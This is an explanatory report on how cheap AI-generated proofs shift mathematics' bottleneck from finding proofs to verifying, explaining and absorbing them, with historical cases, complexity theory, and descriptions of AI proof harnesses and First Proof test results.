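# From proof scarcity to proof abundance: how cheap machine-made proofs move the bottleneck in mathematics

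## What a proof is, and the claim that proofs have become abundant

Proof abundance is a state of mathematics in which candidate proofs arrive faster than mathematicians can check, explain and absorb them. For most of its history, mathematics has been in a state of proof scarcity, in which proofs were rare and finding one was the hard step. Both terms come from the mathematician Terence Tao. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) argues that capable AI systems will move mathematics from scarcity to abundance, and that its journals, prizes and careers are not ready for the change.

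### Theorems, conjectures and proofs

A proof is an argument that derives a mathematical statement by logical steps from axioms, definitions and earlier results. A statement that has a proof is a theorem, and one that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved is a conjecture. Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Despite its name, it was a conjecture for more than 350 years. By 1993 mathematicians had used computers to confirm it for every exponent up to four million, but infinitely many exponents remained. Andrew Wiles's proof, published in 1995, covered all of them.

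Mathematicians rarely disagree for long about whether an argument is a proof. Klowden and Tao (2026) explain in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that this is because a skeptic can in principle insist that the author spell out the argument until every step is a plain use of an axiom or a rule of logic. They give the example of Edward Nelson, who claimed in 2011 that the standard axioms of arithmetic contradict one another. Hardly anyone expected that to be true. Critics found a subtle flaw in the argument, and Nelson acknowledged the flaw and withdrew the claim.

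Authors almost never do spell everything out. Here is a two-line proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, much as a textbook might give it:

> Let m = 2a and n = 2b.
> Then m + n = 2(a + b), which is even.

This is an informal proof, meaning a proof in ordinary mathematical prose that leaves routine steps to the reader. The reader has to know that "even" means "twice a whole number", that a and b are whole numbers, and that 2a + 2b equals 2(a + b). A formal proof leaves none of this out, because its author writes it in a precise language so that a program can check every step. In the language Lean the same argument looks like this:

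```
theorem even_sum (m n a b : Nat) (hm : m = 2 * a) (hn : n = 2 * b) :
    m + n = 2 * (a + b) := by
  rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first two lines state the theorem. They declare four natural numbers, name the two assumptions `hm` and `hn`, and put the conclusion after the colon. The last line is the proof. It tells Lean to replace m with 2a and n with 2b, and to multiply out 2(a + b) using the distributive law, which is named `Nat.mul_add` in Lean's library. Both sides of the equation are then the same expression, so Lean accepts the proof. If the author forgets `Nat.mul_add`, Lean rejects the proof, although no human reader would have noticed the omission.

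In research the gap between the two kinds of proof is far wider. De Toffoli and Duede point out in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that published proofs often contain tacit assumptions, missing steps and small mistakes. Readers use shared background knowledge to fill the holes. Filling them for a machine used to be very laborious. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and ran to about 500,000 lines.

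People write and check formal proofs in software called proof assistants, such as Rocq, Isabelle, HOL Light and Lean. Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, is the most popular with mathematicians. A small part of the program, the kernel, accepts or rejects each step, so trust in a formal proof depends mainly on the kernel and very little on the author. Lean's users share a library called Mathlib, which according to Hales contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors. Anyone can cite a theorem from it instead of proving it again. AI systems can now do much of the translation from prose into Lean, a task known as autoformalization. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI system had produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

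### From an idea to a textbook

A mathematician who has found a proof usually writes it up as a preprint, a paper that anyone can read online before a journal has reviewed it. Colleagues read it and invite the author to give talks. The author sends the paper to a journal, where an editor asks one or more unpaid experts, called referees, whether the result is correct, new, clear and important enough to print. Checking a significant result usually takes months (Yates 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

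Publication comes roughly midway through a proof's development. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), by Tao and 24 other Fields medalists, describes a long process of talks, discussions and simplifications that ideally ends with a textbook version a graduate student or even an undergraduate can study. Szemerédi's theorem, a 1975 result about evenly spaced patterns in sets of whole numbers, went through such a process. Its first proof was complicated and opaque, and mathematicians celebrated the more illuminating proofs that followed, although they already knew the theorem was true. When the example came up after a talk at Stanford in spring 2026, Tao remarked that the first person to prove a theorem is often not the best person to explain it (*New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*).

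Mathematicians do not always absorb a new proof. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026), a mathematician at MIT, gives the example of Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the abc conjecture, a problem in number theory. Cohn has not studied the papers and assumes for the sake of argument that the proof is valid. Even so, other mathematicians have not been able to understand it fully, and it has had much less effect than a proof of such a conjecture should have.

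### Tao's pipeline

Tao's essay grew out of a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. It opens with a deliberately vague conjecture that some AI tools will soon, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, with some rate of success. Each way of filling in "some" gives a different conjecture. Mathematicians can carry on as before if even the weak versions are false, but they can hardly do so if the strongest are true. Tao thinks the public evidence is poor, because companies announce successes and keep quiet about failures, the number of attempts and the computing costs. He therefore asks readers to assume, as a working hypothesis, that a reasonably strong version is true, whether or not they believe it or want it. He then asks what mathematicians would want from problem solving in that case.

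Mathematicians have rarely had to say what their goal is, because the number of solved problems was a fair measure of the field's health. A person who solved a hard problem tended to invent a technique along the way, train students in it and attract others to the area. An AI system can produce the solution without the rest, and if people focus too hard on the number of solved problems, it stops measuring the field's health. Tao makes five attempts to write down the real goal.

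He starts with the obvious goal, which is to solve as many open problems as possible. This involves only proof generation, which means finding an argument meant to establish a given statement. Anyone who pursues quantity alone will produce wrong proofs. This problem is older than AI, and mathematicians with public email addresses regularly receive purported proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about the prime numbers.

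The next version therefore adds proof verification, which means establishing that the argument is logically correct, by human reading or by machine. But a proof may be correct even if nobody understands it, including the person who prompted the AI system for it. Tao sees this starting to happen on the Erdős problems website, which collects open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In August 2026, the site already held dozens of AI-generated submissions. A substantial number of them had no expert volunteer to vouch for them, and several submitters had said they were unqualified to do so themselves.

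So the third version also requires clear exposition of the proof. In his view, AI systems write with nearly flawless grammar but often dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the new ones. Because even a readable proof may go unread, the fourth version requires other mathematicians to digest the result, accept it and use it in their own work. Authors can encourage this by explaining how they found the proof and where they went wrong, but they cannot do it for their readers.

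The fifth version adds canonicalization, in which mathematicians restate the result in its natural generality, find "its right proof rather than its first proof", and add it to textbooks and the standard toolkit. Tao considers this the slowest and most valuable stage. According to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), he said in the July lecture that engineers and physicists want the textbooks and will not search through recent journal papers. AI systems also got much of their mathematical skill from training on theories that people had already organized.

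The full chain consists of generation, verification, exposition, acceptance and canonicalization, and only generation was ever an explicit goal. In the Stanford talk, Tao had used a shorter version that grouped everything after verification as proof digestion, in which mathematicians come to understand, explain, accept and reuse a result. He also explained there that the single goal had worked so well because, until about 2025, generating, verifying and digesting a proof were all hard, and roughly equally hard, so a person who had spent months finding a proof had usually done much of the other work too. Tao concedes that the chain is a simplification, and it leaves out theory building, which he ranks at least as high as problem solving.

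### What the argument predicts, and on what conditions

A chain of stages moves at the pace of its slowest member. If g proofs a month reach a stage that can handle only c, the backlog grows by g − c every month. Tao expects four such backlogs:

1. AI-generated proofs pile up faster than anyone can verify them.
2. Verified proofs pile up faster than anyone can give them a readable write-up.
3. Proofs that are both correct and well written overwhelm peer review, which depends on volunteer experts.
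4. Published proofs become too numerous for the community to work into definitive form.

He calls this "proof indigestion". Proofs are abundant in this sense when they arrive faster than mathematicians can digest them. Many problems can still remain open, and Tao notes in his lecture slides *Math 2.0* (2026) that most problems at the frontier are unsolved even after massive spending on computation. A field could in principle also reach abundance without AI, by losing referees. The literature was growing, proofs were getting longer and refereeing was under strain well before the present AI systems arrived, and Tao expects AI to make these stresses markedly worse.

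The prediction depends on AI tools becoming reasonably capable and on mathematicians not changing their policies and culture in response. An AI system's failure on some problem is therefore evidence against the assumption about capability, but not against the reasoning that follows from it. To find out whether a backlog exists, one has to look at what is waiting at each stage, because even a spectacular success does not show that there is one.

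If AI tools become good at a reasonable fraction of research tasks, they may speed up the later stages as well. Tao expects them to improve considerably at exposition, which would leave fewer proofs without a readable write-up and send more papers to referees. His argument for a lasting backlog of undigested proofs needs a stage that AI cannot speed up. His two candidates are acceptance, which happens in other people's minds, outside the control of authors and their tools, and canonicalization, which takes broad agreement across a field. If AI could make either much faster, his argument would be much weaker.

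Outside his August essay, Tao states the conclusion without an "if". In spring 2026 he wrote on the social network Mastodon that mathematics was already in transition from scarcity to abundance, and in his October slides he described it as "now entering" the new era. Since he had made up his mind months before the essay, its "if" is best read as a way of getting people who disagree about AI to discuss their goals.

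### Cheap proofs, slow checking, slow understanding

Discussion of proof abundance often conflates three claims that need separate evidence: that proofs are now easy to generate, that verification is the bottleneck, and that understanding is the bottleneck.

Tao cites the second round of First Proof as evidence that proofs can now be generated cheaply. This independent test used ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. Four AI systems attempted them, and expert referees graded the answers. Seven of the problems received at least one solution that needed no more than minor revisions. Computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem, which is very little for research mathematics, though that figure excludes the expert grading. A better-known remark of Tao's, reported in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, is weaker support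 than it looks, because he was speaking of ideas and theories for scientific problems rather than proofs.

In the same interview he named checking and evaluating those ideas as the new bottleneck. There is good reason to agree when proofs are written in ordinary prose. Tao reported that the Erdős website had nearly twenty claimed solutions awaiting assessment in spring 2026, up from one or two at a time in the past. A proof written in Lean can be checked much faster. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, made with the company's AI system Claude, as about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib certified that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib states it.

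The same proof is the clearest evidence that understanding can be the bottleneck. It came without a paper that a person could read, and Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new AI-assisted results from most to least "digested" and put this one last. He put first a result on the equations of fluid flow that had both a readable proof and a Lean version. Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, predicts that the results in a large collection of manuscripts from OpenAI will turn out to be true, but considers it undetermined whether the manuscripts contain readable proofs that lead to understanding.

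Verification and understanding can be bottlenecks at the same time, for different proofs. A prose submission on the Erdős website still needs to be checked, while the Riemann proof still needs an explanation. Better autoformalization would help check the submission, but it would probably also produce more proofs that are certified and unexplained.

De Toffoli and Duede would not count that stock as proofs, because they define a proof as something that people can share and follow and that gives them insight. On their account, AI has not yet proved the Riemann hypothesis, and proofs are about as scarce as ever. Tao uses the word in its usual sense, but he considers a proof incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even after formal verification.

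## Finding and checking proofs before AI

The idea that mathematics is moving from proof scarcity to proof abundance assumes that proofs used to be hard to find and easy to check. If so, mathematicians should be able to sort through large numbers of machine-made proofs without much trouble, but if checking was already hard, AI is making an old problem worse. Computer scientists have stated the assumption precisely for formal proofs. But nearly all the proofs that mathematicians wrote before AI were informal, and a few of those took longer to check than to find.

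### Formal proofs in theory

A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. One rule is that A and "if A then B" together give B. A proof that is n symbols long has at most n lines. For each line, a program may have to search through the pairs of earlier lines for two that justify it. There are fewer than n² such pairs, so the whole check takes fewer than n³ comparisons. When n is 1,000, that is under a billion comparisons, which a laptop can do easily.

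To find a proof of the same length, a program could write out every possible string of n symbols and check each one. But even an alphabet of two symbols gives 2ⁿ strings, which is a 302-digit number for n = 1,000. Aaronson (2011) points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before a computer has tried them all. A much faster method than blind search may exist, but nobody has found one that works for all statements.

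Computer scientists call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The class NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, however hard it may be to find one. Sudoku on grids of any size is an example of a problem in NP. Checking a completed grid takes only one look at each row, column and box, but filling one in may require trying a great many possibilities. Every problem in P is also in NP, but whether the two classes are the same is still an open question, known as the P versus NP problem.

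The hardest problems in NP are the NP-complete ones. An efficient method for any of them would give an efficient method for every problem in NP. Sudoku is NP-complete, and so is deciding whether a statement has a formal proof of at most n symbols. Buss (1995), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*, proved that the proof problem is NP-complete even in propositional logic, a simple system that deals only with whole statements and connectives such as "and" and "not". If P and NP are different, no efficient method can find short proofs for all statements that have them. Nobody has proved that P and NP are different, but Aaronson reports that essentially all complexity theorists work on that assumption.

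### Gödel's letter

In the 1930s, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. On 20 March 1956, some fifteen years before computer scientists defined NP-completeness, the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann about a version of this problem that limits the length of the proof (Gödel, 1956).

Let ψ(F, n) be the number of steps a machine needs to decide whether the formula F has a proof of n symbols, and let φ(n) be the largest value of ψ(F, n) over all formulas F. Gödel asked how fast φ(n) grows for the best possible machine. He stated that it is at least k·n for some constant k, and Buss later proved this. If φ(n) grew only about as fast as k·n or k·n², a machine could completely replace the mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. Mathematicians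 could choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem.

Gödel considered it quite possible that φ(n) grows this slowly, since he knew of no better lower bound than k·n. Such slow growth would mean only that a clever method reduces the work of trial and error from N steps to about log N, which mathematicians had managed for other finite problems. He wondered whether the same was true of testing whether a number is prime. Mathematicians have since found a polynomial-time test for primes, but not for whether a short proof exists. Urquhart writes in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* that the letter came to light only around 1989 and that one can see in it the first formulation of P versus NP.

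### What the theory leaves open

A proof is easy to check only relative to its length, and a short statement may need an enormous proof. *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (Dean and Naibo, 2024) discusses a 1974 result by Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin about the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but without multiplication. A program can in principle determine whether any statement in this arithmetic is true. Yet for some true statements of length n, even the shortest proof grows in length like 2^(2^(cn)), where c is a positive constant. Once n is moderately large, no computer could store such a proof, let alone check it.

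The philosophers Dean and Naibo use results of this kind to argue that finding proofs is inherently difficult for any computer, and that AI will therefore not make it much easier. They also discuss an important objection, which is that these results concern infinite families of statements, whereas mathematicians want to settle particular ones. NP-completeness describes how the work of solving a problem grows, in the worst case, as the instances get larger, and a single statement has no such growth. If the statement has a proof, some program contains that proof and prints it without any search, even if nobody yet knows how to write the program. So complexity theory does not show that the Riemann hypothesis, or any other single statement, is hard to prove.

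The statements that interest mathematicians may also be easier or harder than average. Dean and Naibo compare them with the Mersenne numbers, which have the form 2ᵐ − 1. Mathematicians have long been able to test whether a Mersenne number is prime much more easily than general methods allow. If the open problems people choose to work on are special in a similar way, a computer might solve many of them even though the general problem is intractable.

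In 2024 Dean and Naibo knew of no high-profile open question that a computer had resolved, and they conceded that such a case would be "highly germane" to their argument. The Riemann hypothesis was one of their examples, so Alpöge's proof of it is the kind of case they had in mind. The proof is compatible with every theorem they cite, but it shows that those theorems are a poor guide to what AI can do with the questions mathematicians actually ask. No theorem supports the belief that proofs are hard to find for such questions, which comes from long experience of human effort.

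### Why informal proofs are harder to check

An informal proof leaves out steps that a careful reader has to put back. Dean and Naibo quote the logician Jeremy Avigad, who calls an informal proof "a form of data compression". Their example is the familiar proof that √2 is irrational, which supposes that √2 equals a fraction a/b in lowest terms. A formal version has to justify the assumption that such a fraction is available. Any reader can supply that step, but in a research paper each missing step is a small theorem that the reader has to prove, so checking an informal proof includes some proof generation. This may take an expert seconds and an outsider days. Readers can't tell from the text alone whether the author left out a step because it is easy or whether nobody can supply it.

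Referees do not usually go through a paper in this way. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) collects evidence about what they do. The mathematician Melvyn Nathanson thought that most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed. Interviews with editors of leading journals suggest that they first ask for quick opinions on a paper's importance, and that the check for correctness comes later, is slow and does not guarantee that the paper is correct. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, has some grounds for grievance because a number theory journal had returned his own paper without a full review, but most of the testimony he cites comes from mathematicians and scholars who have studied them. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medalist, discovered years after publication that a key lemma in one of his important papers was wrong. He concluded that such errors survive because nobody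 checks the hard technical arguments of a trusted author in detail. Mathematicians partly make up for this by using and re-proving one another's results. In a 1979 essay, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis based their confidence in theorems on this social process.

Few people can check a difficult paper, and only some of them are willing to. The reviewer of Fukui's paper explained that claimed solutions to the problem almost always contain a subtle mistake, and that hardly any number theorist would agree to look for it. Fukui later found a gap in the paper when he tried to formalize the argument in Lean.

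Refereeing can work very well when a paper gets enough expert attention. Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. One of the referees, Nick Katz, then asked questions that exposed a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor needed about a year to repair. Ordinary papers get far less attention than this one, which, as Fukui notes, was the most important result in decades and was read by the best possible experts.

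### When checking was the expensive step

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions always differ. Francis Guthrie conjectured it in 1852. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the mistake in it more than a decade later. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer.

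Appel and Haken supposed that the theorem was false and looked at a smallest map that needs five colours. They listed small patterns of regions and showed that every such map must contain at least one of them. They also showed that each pattern is "reducible", which means that one can replace it with something smaller and still have a map that needs five colours. That contradicts the choice of a smallest map, so no such map exists. A computer checked that the patterns were reducible, which took over a thousand hours according to Adam Marblestone in the magazine Asterisk. Appel and Haken checked by hand, through about 10,000 cases, that every such map must contain one of the patterns.

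Many mathematicians objected to the use of a computer in the earlier proof of the four-colour theorem. Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1996), in *A New Proof of the Four-Colour Theorem*, were more worried about the part meant for human readers, because as far as they knew nobody had independently checked all of it. They tried to read the proof in 1993 and soon gave up. Just to check the reducible patterns, they would have had to write their own programs and type in descriptions of 1,478 graphs. They decided it would be "easier, and more fun, to make up our own proof", and did so in a year. Although they had the earlier proof's general approach to follow, four experts still expected producing a proof to take less effort than checking one, the reverse of what this report's premise would suggest.

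The new proof needed only 633 patterns. A person could check the part that corresponds to Appel and Haken's hand-checking in a few months, and a computer could check it in a few minutes. Appel and Haken's proof contained errors of detail that needed fixing, according to *The Four Color Theorem* (2009), a blog post by the computer scientist Richard Lipton. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the theorem in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. Mathematicians are still looking for a proof that people can check without a computer. A team of six posted a more efficient proof in March 2026, after nearly a decade of work, but it too relies on a computer, according to Quanta Magazine (2026).

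The classification of the finite simple groups had a different problem. People did most of the work on the proof, but it was too long for anyone to read. Mathematicians use finite groups to describe symmetry. The simple ones are the building blocks of the rest, and the classification lists them all. Its proof consists of hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors. Mathematicians announced in 1983 that it was complete, but the case of the "quasithin" groups remained open until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith settled it in 2004, in more than 1,200 pages. Fukui notes that no referee ever read the whole proof. Checking one article does not show that the articles together cover every case, and for 21 years after the announcement they did not. Mathematicians are still writing a second, more orderly version, and the company Axiom Math announced a machine-checked one in October 2026.

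The best-documented case is Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson announced the proof in August 1998, with about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. *Proving the Proof* (Szpiro, 2006) describes how the *Annals of Mathematics* tried to check it. Most journals use one to three referees, but the editor Robert MacPherson assigned twelve, who held seminars for whole academic years. Because they could not inspect all the code, they reconstructed the thinking behind each step and tested the results for consistency. In July 2002 their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they had found no errors and were 99 percent certain the proof was correct. MacPherson wrote to Hales that the referees would never be able to certify it,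 "because they have run out of energy".

The complete proof appeared in 2006, nearly eight years after Hales submitted it, and still without full certification. The referees were right to keep some doubt, because when Hales and others later rewrote the proof in greater detail, they noticed that one of the published arguments was incomplete. *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) adds the substantial new argument needed to complete it. Most of the other errors the paper lists are minor.

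In January 2003, without waiting for the journal, Hales announced a project to produce a formal proof, which he and a large international team completed in August 2014. Counting from 1998, it took 16 years to verify a proof on which Hales had worked full time for less than five. The formal proof alone took about 20 work-years, while Hales and Ferguson spent fewer than ten on the original proof between 1994 and 1998. This is an imperfect counterexample to Dean and Naibo's view that finding an informal proof is typically harder than formalizing it, because some of the 20 work-years went into finding a better proof. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that until shortly before the end he could always advance the project more by improving the mathematics than by formalizing what he had.

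Once the formal proof existed, it was easy to check, much as the theory predicts. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2017) reports that a computer can check the main part in about 40 minutes. Checking a set of nearly a thousand inequalities takes about 5,000 hours of processor time, because the proof assistant carries out even simple arithmetic as a series of logical steps. Anyone with enough computing time can repeat the whole check, whereas a second panel of referees would have had to start again.

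Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, a question about three-dimensional spaces that dates from 1904, without a computer. He posted the proof in three preprints in 2002 and 2003 and never sent them to a journal. Several teams of mathematicians checked his arguments and wrote long accounts that filled in what he had left out. His colleagues had accepted the proof by 2006, when he declined a Fields Medal for the work. Finding the proof was surely harder than checking it, since the problem had been open for about a century. But checking it still took years of work by some of the few people able to do it, and they would hardly have done as much for a less famous problem.

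### How far the premise holds

A formal proof takes little effort to check, but before AI systems could translate prose into Lean, a person had to write it. Writing and checking it could take more work than finding the original argument, so mathematicians formalized few new results.

The premise is also roughly true of an ordinary research paper, which is fairly short and uses methods that several experts know. A referee may need months to read what took the author years to find. But referees shorten the work by skipping steps and trusting authors with a good record, so a full check would take longer.

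The premise fails for very long proofs and for proofs that depend on large computations. The cases above are famous because they were unusual, so they don't show how often this happened, but they do show how much work a single check could take. The *Annals* could find twelve referees for one paper and wear them out, but it could not have done so every month. Mathematicians coped because such proofs were rare. Tao's remark that generating, verifying and digesting a proof were about equally hard until recently fits this history better than the premise does.

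How hard a long machine-made proof is to check therefore depends very much on its form. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was certified in a day because it was in Lean. If he had released only the 250,000 pages of prose, referees would have faced a text a thousand times as long as the one the Kepler panel could not fully certify.

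## How AI systems produce proofs, at what cost and how often correctly

How much checking machine-made proofs need depends on how AI systems produce them and how often the results are wrong. The simplest method is to give a language model the problem and ask for a proof. OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro this way in the June 2026 round of First Proof, the independent test on unpublished research problems. The prompt, reproduced in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), asks for a complete and rigorous proof, organized into lemmas, with a proof or a careful citation for every intermediate statement. It also tells the model to work very hard and not to return until the proof is complete. The model generates a long chain of reasoning and then an answer, which no other program checks.

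### How a harness works

Armstrong, Kempe and Munos, in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, describe their attempt at an earlier round of the test, and one of their lessons is "One prompt isn't enough." Many teams therefore use a harness, which is code that calls a language model repeatedly to propose, criticize and revise a proof. Harnesses differ in detail, but a typical one works like this:

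1. Several copies of the model, called workers, try different lines of attack in parallel. Each writes down a proof or a lemma that might help.
2. A fresh instance of the model, which has not seen how the worker arrived at the argument, reads it and looks for errors and gaps.
3. The worker gets the objections and either repairs the argument or abandons it. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the argument passes or the budget runs out.
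4. The harness selects the arguments that passed and discards the rest.
5. The model writes up the chosen argument as a paper, together with the lemmas it depends on.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harness called Ansatz that also keeps a long-term memory. It stores accepted lemmas and their dependencies, so if a lemma turns out to be wrong, the harness can withdraw everything built on it. Another copy of the model, the curator, keeps a map of plans, counterexamples and dead ends, and scores the open routes by how promising they look. Workers consult the map before choosing their next step, so work on a problem can continue long after a single session would have filled the model's context window.

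The critic in step 2 has to be a fresh instance because a model often misses the errors in its own work. In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues let the harness accept results that had passed only self-review, and later gave 206 of them to a fresh verifier, which rejected 20. The 206 were not a random sample, so the true error rate may differ, and the verifier was also a language model that could be wrong.

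*Viva La Vida* (2026) describes one pass through such a loop. A worker running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly answered 3/5 and wrongly claimed that a known bound of 2/3 was too weak. The harness sent the attempt to three verifiers built on different companies' models. Two rejected it for mathematical reasons. The third returned only a technical error, but the harness recorded this as a rejection, so its log shows three rejections instead of two. This did no harm because the attempt was wrong anyway, but the same fault could just as easily have counted against a correct proof.

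A harness can find proofs that its base model misses. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives several examples. GPT-5.5 Pro found no solution to a problem about matroids, structures that generalize the idea of linear independence, but a harness called Danus, built on GPT-5.5, solved it in about five days. GPT-6 Astra failed to find a new proof of a conjecture of Hartshorne in algebraic geometry even with an expert's guidance, but a harness built on it found one unaided in 20 hours. These are successes selected by a developer of the harnesses, so they don't show how often a harness helps. A harness also costs more to run because it makes extra model calls. *QED* (2026) describes an open-source harness that cost about $50 to $1,000 for each of five cases from experts' research.

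### Searching for a formal proof

Other systems search for a formal proof from the start and use the proof assistant Lean to check it. In the basic version, the model writes Lean code and revises it in response to Lean's error messages until Lean accepts it or the money runs out. *OEIS Open* (2026) tests such a system on open conjectures about number sequences. It gives the model a command line, a text editor and a tool that shows the remaining time and budget. The budget is usually $50 per conjecture.

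Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, a more elaborate system, keeps a population of proof sketches, which are Lean files that compile but have gaps, each marked with the placeholder `sorry`. Copies of a language model pick a sketch and modify it using Lean's feedback. They can send a single gap to AlphaProof, a specialized program that searches through possible Lean steps. The process ends when a sketch has no `sorry` left and passes a final validation.

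Checking a proof takes much less time than generating it. In the free Lean proving service that *Eureka* (2026) describes, the model's generation takes 86 percent of the running time and Lean's checking takes 9 percent. Proving problems with known solutions has become very cheap. Eureka spends 17 cents per problem, including failed attempts, on a benchmark drawn from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. On Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), another benchmark of formal proofs, four systems had scored 100 percent by late October, at a cost of $0.56 to $9.35 per problem.

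Formal search works on fewer problems than a harness that writes proofs in prose. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that it requires a problem that can be stated with the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, or short additions to them. A failed search also doesn't show that the model had no proof, because the model may have found a correct argument that uses a standard theorem missing from Mathlib, which it would have to prove from scratch.

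### First Proof, February 2026

First Proof provides the main controlled evidence on proofs written in prose, although its first round was not controlled. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten questions from their own research. They had already proved each answer in roughly five pages or less, and none of the proofs had appeared online. The public had about a week to attempt the questions before the answers were released. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) set no grading scheme and stated that the questions should not count as a benchmark.

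Participants ran their own systems, so nobody could verify how much people had helped. OpenAI acknowledged that for some problems, people had picked the best of a few attempts to submit. The mathematician Daniel Litt estimated in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the models together had solved "maybe eight" of the ten problems, while also producing "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

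### First Proof, June 2026

For the second batch, the organizers ran every test themselves. They collected ten new problems whose authors had unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. Before choosing the ten, the organizers had several models try the candidates for up to 30 minutes each. None solved any of the ten, so the problems were probably harder for AI than an average lemma from a mathematician's notes.

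Four systems took part. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with the single prompt described above. Two were harnesses built on the same model: ProofCouncil, from a team based mainly at ETH Zürich and Aarhus University, and Moonshot, from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The fourth was Princeton's harness, Momus, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each system received the problems once, had 24 hours and got no human help. They produced 39 solutions instead of 40 because errors in OpenAI's service left ProofCouncil without an answer to problem 6.

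About 30 experts then refereed the solutions much as they would for a journal, with two or three referees for each. The systems were given animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, in place of their own. The organizers used the referees' reports to give each solution one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. An error counted as minor if the referee was confident that a mathematician in the field could fix it without anyone reviewing the correction. A correct and comprehensible solution got at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. The top two grades count as a pass, so the mathematics in a passing solution is essentially right, but the paper may still be unpublishable.

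The grades and computing costs were as follows. The costs for Momus are estimates from list prices.

| Problem | ProofCouncil | UCLA Moonshot | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | minor, $49 | minor, $189 | minor, $13 | reject, $142 |
| 2. Discrete geometry | minor, $86 | minor, $562 | minor, $12 | reject, $85 |
| 3. Discrete probability | minor, $712 | reject, $637 | reject, $16 | reject, $80 |
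| 4. Metric geometry | reject, $951 | reject, $208 | reject, $10 | reject, $79 |
| 5. Stochastic equations | flawless, $313 | reject, $642 | reject, $11 | reject, $61 |
| 6. Lattice theory | no answer | flawless, $218 | flawless, $11 | reject, $72 |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | flawless, $44 | minor, $480 | flawless, $13 | minor, $115 |
| 8. Matroids | reject, $321 | major, $757 | reject, $14 | reject, $198 |
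| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | minor, $36 | minor, $516 | minor, $8 | reject, $81 |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | major, $673 | reject, $589 | major, $8 | reject, $100 |
| Passes and total cost | 6, $3,186 | 5, $4,799 | 5, $117 | 1, $1,014 |

Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed, three needed major revisions and 19 were rejected. Seven problems had at least one passing solution. No system made substantial progress on problem 4.

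The UCLA harness passed the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, at 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil cost 27 times as much as the plain model and passed two problems that the plain model failed. It would probably have passed problem 6 as well, since the plain model did. Momus did badly, but its team reported that timeouts had corrupted the run, so its score is weak evidence about the design.

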